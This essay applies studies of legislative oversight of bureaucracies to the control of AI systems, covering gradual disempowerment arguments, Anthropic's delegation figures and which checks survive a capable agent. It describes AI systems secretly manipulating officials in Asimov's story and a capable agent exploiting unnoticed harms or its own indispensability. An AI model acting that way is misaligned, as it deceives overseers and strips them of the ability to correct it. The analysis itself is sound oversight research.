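American political scientists of the 1980s thought legislatures were less helpless than Weber and Niskanen had supposed. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of watching an agency. In a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's work. With fire alarms, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing, complain and seek a remedy. Congress conducts few patrols, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that this is a sensible choice rather than neglect.

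Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 50 are bad. An inspector who checks 200 at random will find one bad decision on average. If one in five victims complains, ten bad decisions come to light, at almost no expense to the legislature. The people who complain know the most about the harm, and Weber thought businesses could know as much as officials for the same reason. But well-organised groups complain more than others, so an agency may learn to harm people who are unlikely to be heard.

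Procedural rules can draw out complaints before an agency acts. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that agencies find it harder to present Congress with a policy already in place if they have to announce a proposal, accept comments and explain their decision. The directors never had this protection against Clive. A legislature can also employ its own experts. Since the 1970s, the Congressional Budget Office has given Congress forecasts independent of the president's staff.

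There is evidence that agencies respond to the politicians who oversee them. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Mark Moran found that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, had chosen cases that closely followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee overseeing it. Critics called the agency out of control when Congress turned against it in 1979 and 1980, but by then the subcommittee's membership had changed, and its preferences with it. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman studied seven agencies in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991) and found that the output of all seven responded to political pressure under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Appointing new leaders had the largest effect, ahead of budgets, legislation and signals from Congress.

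These studies refute the claim that expert agencies do as they like. But the studies relied on things outsiders can count, such as cases and inspections, so they provide less evidence about choices that only the agency understands. A lack of congressional hearings is also hard to interpret, since it might mean that the agency obeys Congress or that nobody in Congress has noticed what the agency is doing.

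### Advice that allows for disobedience

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), intelligent Machines advise the officials who run the world economy. The officials are free to ignore the advice. Small things start to go wrong. A steelworks produces too much, a canal falls behind schedule and a factory lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that members of a society opposed to the Machines are disobeying them on purpose.

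The robot psychologist Susan Calvin replies that disobedience would make no difference, because the Machines learn to correct for it. If a manager always cuts the recommended output by a tenth, a Machine will recommend 1,000 tons to get 900. Calvin thinks the Machines caused the failures to move their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm as possible. They do this for humanity's good and keep it secret because knowing would hurt people.

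The officials keep every formal right, and nobody gives them orders. Byerley even has a working fire alarm, since he hears about the failures and investigates them. But he has no independent way to interpret them. When he asks the Machines, they answer that the matter admits of no explanation. Calvin's theory fits the facts, but so would sabotage or a fault in the Machines, and no one in the story can find out which is true.

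Calvin is content with this because she believes the Machines can only want what is good for people. Asimov wrote that into their design. Without it, the story would describe people losing control completely while seeing only a few disappointing production figures.

### Losing control without an opponent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control to AIs that, unlike Asimov's Machines, have no plan. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people. A state relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AIs did most of the work, every state might need its citizens less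 and become less responsive to them.

Competition would push institutions to reduce human oversight, because a company that insisted on close oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A committee that wanted to review an AI's decisions might need more AI to do it. Each step could improve efficiency without requiring any deception.

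Kulveit and colleagues think the usual checks could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on employers but more on the state, which would no longer need them.

The online critique *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them of a disaster, and would be few enough to make a deal. The critique therefore expects that either a small group of people would end up with the power or the AIs would have to be misaligned, meaning that they have aims people did not intend. It guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is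 about ten times less likely than those outcomes. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AIs could be good, since they might be wiser and less selfish than people.

The last point is fair. An institution that follows good advice has not lost control in the sense used here, as long as the advice serves its aims. The argument about truthful assistants is weaker, because it assumes that a leader can tell a truthful assistant from a merely convincing one. The critique itself describes a world in which most people come to prefer AIs that play down the danger, and dismiss the truthful ones as no more honest than the rest. Much also depends on what "aligned" means. AIs that faithfully did what their owners wanted could help every company race to cut its human staff, even if all the owners would have preferred not to race. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* develops this argument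 by describing eight hypothetical ways people could permanently lose power, even though their superhuman advisers are not scheming and the problem of building AIs that accept shutdown has been solved.

The disagreement matters less for a parliament than it seems, because the parliament would lose control even if the power ended up with a few human executives.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, often before the thing they fear has arrived. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

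This objection has a lot of historical support. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which that need fades. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while offices, factories and armies still depend on people, but the losses are also smallest and easiest to ignore at that stage.

### What it means for an AI to lead 26% of the work

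Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides one of the few figures on how much an institution has delegated to AI. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

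The 26% figure measures delegation, which can increase greatly without any loss of control. A surgeon who lets a trainee perform a quarter of the operations may still decide what happens in all of them. But an AI that led only 1% of the work could have too much influence if that 1% included monitoring AIs.

People also seem to have kept making the larger decisions so far. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. These decisions are harder to separate in research, where the choice of the next experiment can determine what the project becomes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude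 matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' control by counting how often their superiors overrule them, but warn that subordinates don't propose what they expect to be rejected. If a company counted how often supervisors overruled its AI, a low count could mean that the AI has learned what they want, or that they have stopped checking. A more direct test, which can't be run on human officials, would be to give a copy of the AI a different aim without telling the reviewers and see whether the company's decisions changed.

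Anthropic also published measures of how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's work at the company shows what a rival source can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even outsiders with full access still have to interpret the evidence, a difficulty the directors would have recognised. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

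### Which defences survive a more capable agent

Complaints should still work well where the harm is obvious to the person who suffers it. A farmer whose subsidy doesn't arrive can report it, however capable the system that failed to pay it. But a capable agent could look for harms that nobody reports. If complaining takes time worth £20, and an agency takes £5 each from 10,000 people, the public loses £50,000 and no single person has a reason to complain. Legislators could respond by letting people combine small claims or by making complaints almost effortless, but neither would help with harms that the victims never noticed.

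Some complaints come from inside an agency, when an official leaks a document or refuses an order. An agency that replaced its staff with copies of one AI would lose this protection, probably without anyone deciding to remove it.

Requiring an agency to give reasons would achieve less with an AI than it does now. A human agency has to work for months on a 300-page justification, which discourages weak proposals, but an AI can write one in minutes. Rules that make an agency wait, or keep its decision reversible while others examine it, are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone recognizing that an argument is misleading. Such rules would have given the directors a real choice about Bengal's taxes, but would have left the emperor's offer unanswered for a year or more.

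Asking for a price per mile also works with a more capable agent, provided the legislature knows that the bureau wants a large budget. The bureau quotes its true cost because lying would shrink its budget, and greater intelligence doesn't change that incentive. Appointments depend even more on knowing what the agent wants. Politicians can judge an appointee by their career, party and friends. Developers choose how to train an AI, but they can't yet determine its aims reliably, so appointment, the most effective instrument in Wood and Waterman's study, may be among the least dependable with an AI.

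Dismissal is useful because the institution doesn't have to understand the agent. It needs only to notice bad results and have someone else who can do the work. The East India Company could always send out another governor. A ministry that had let its own experts go couldn't switch off its AI without stopping the work, and a capable agent would know that. Keeping a second supplier, or enough trained staff to do the job slowly for a few months, would make the threat of dismissal believable, but it would cost money every year and look wasteful in most of them.
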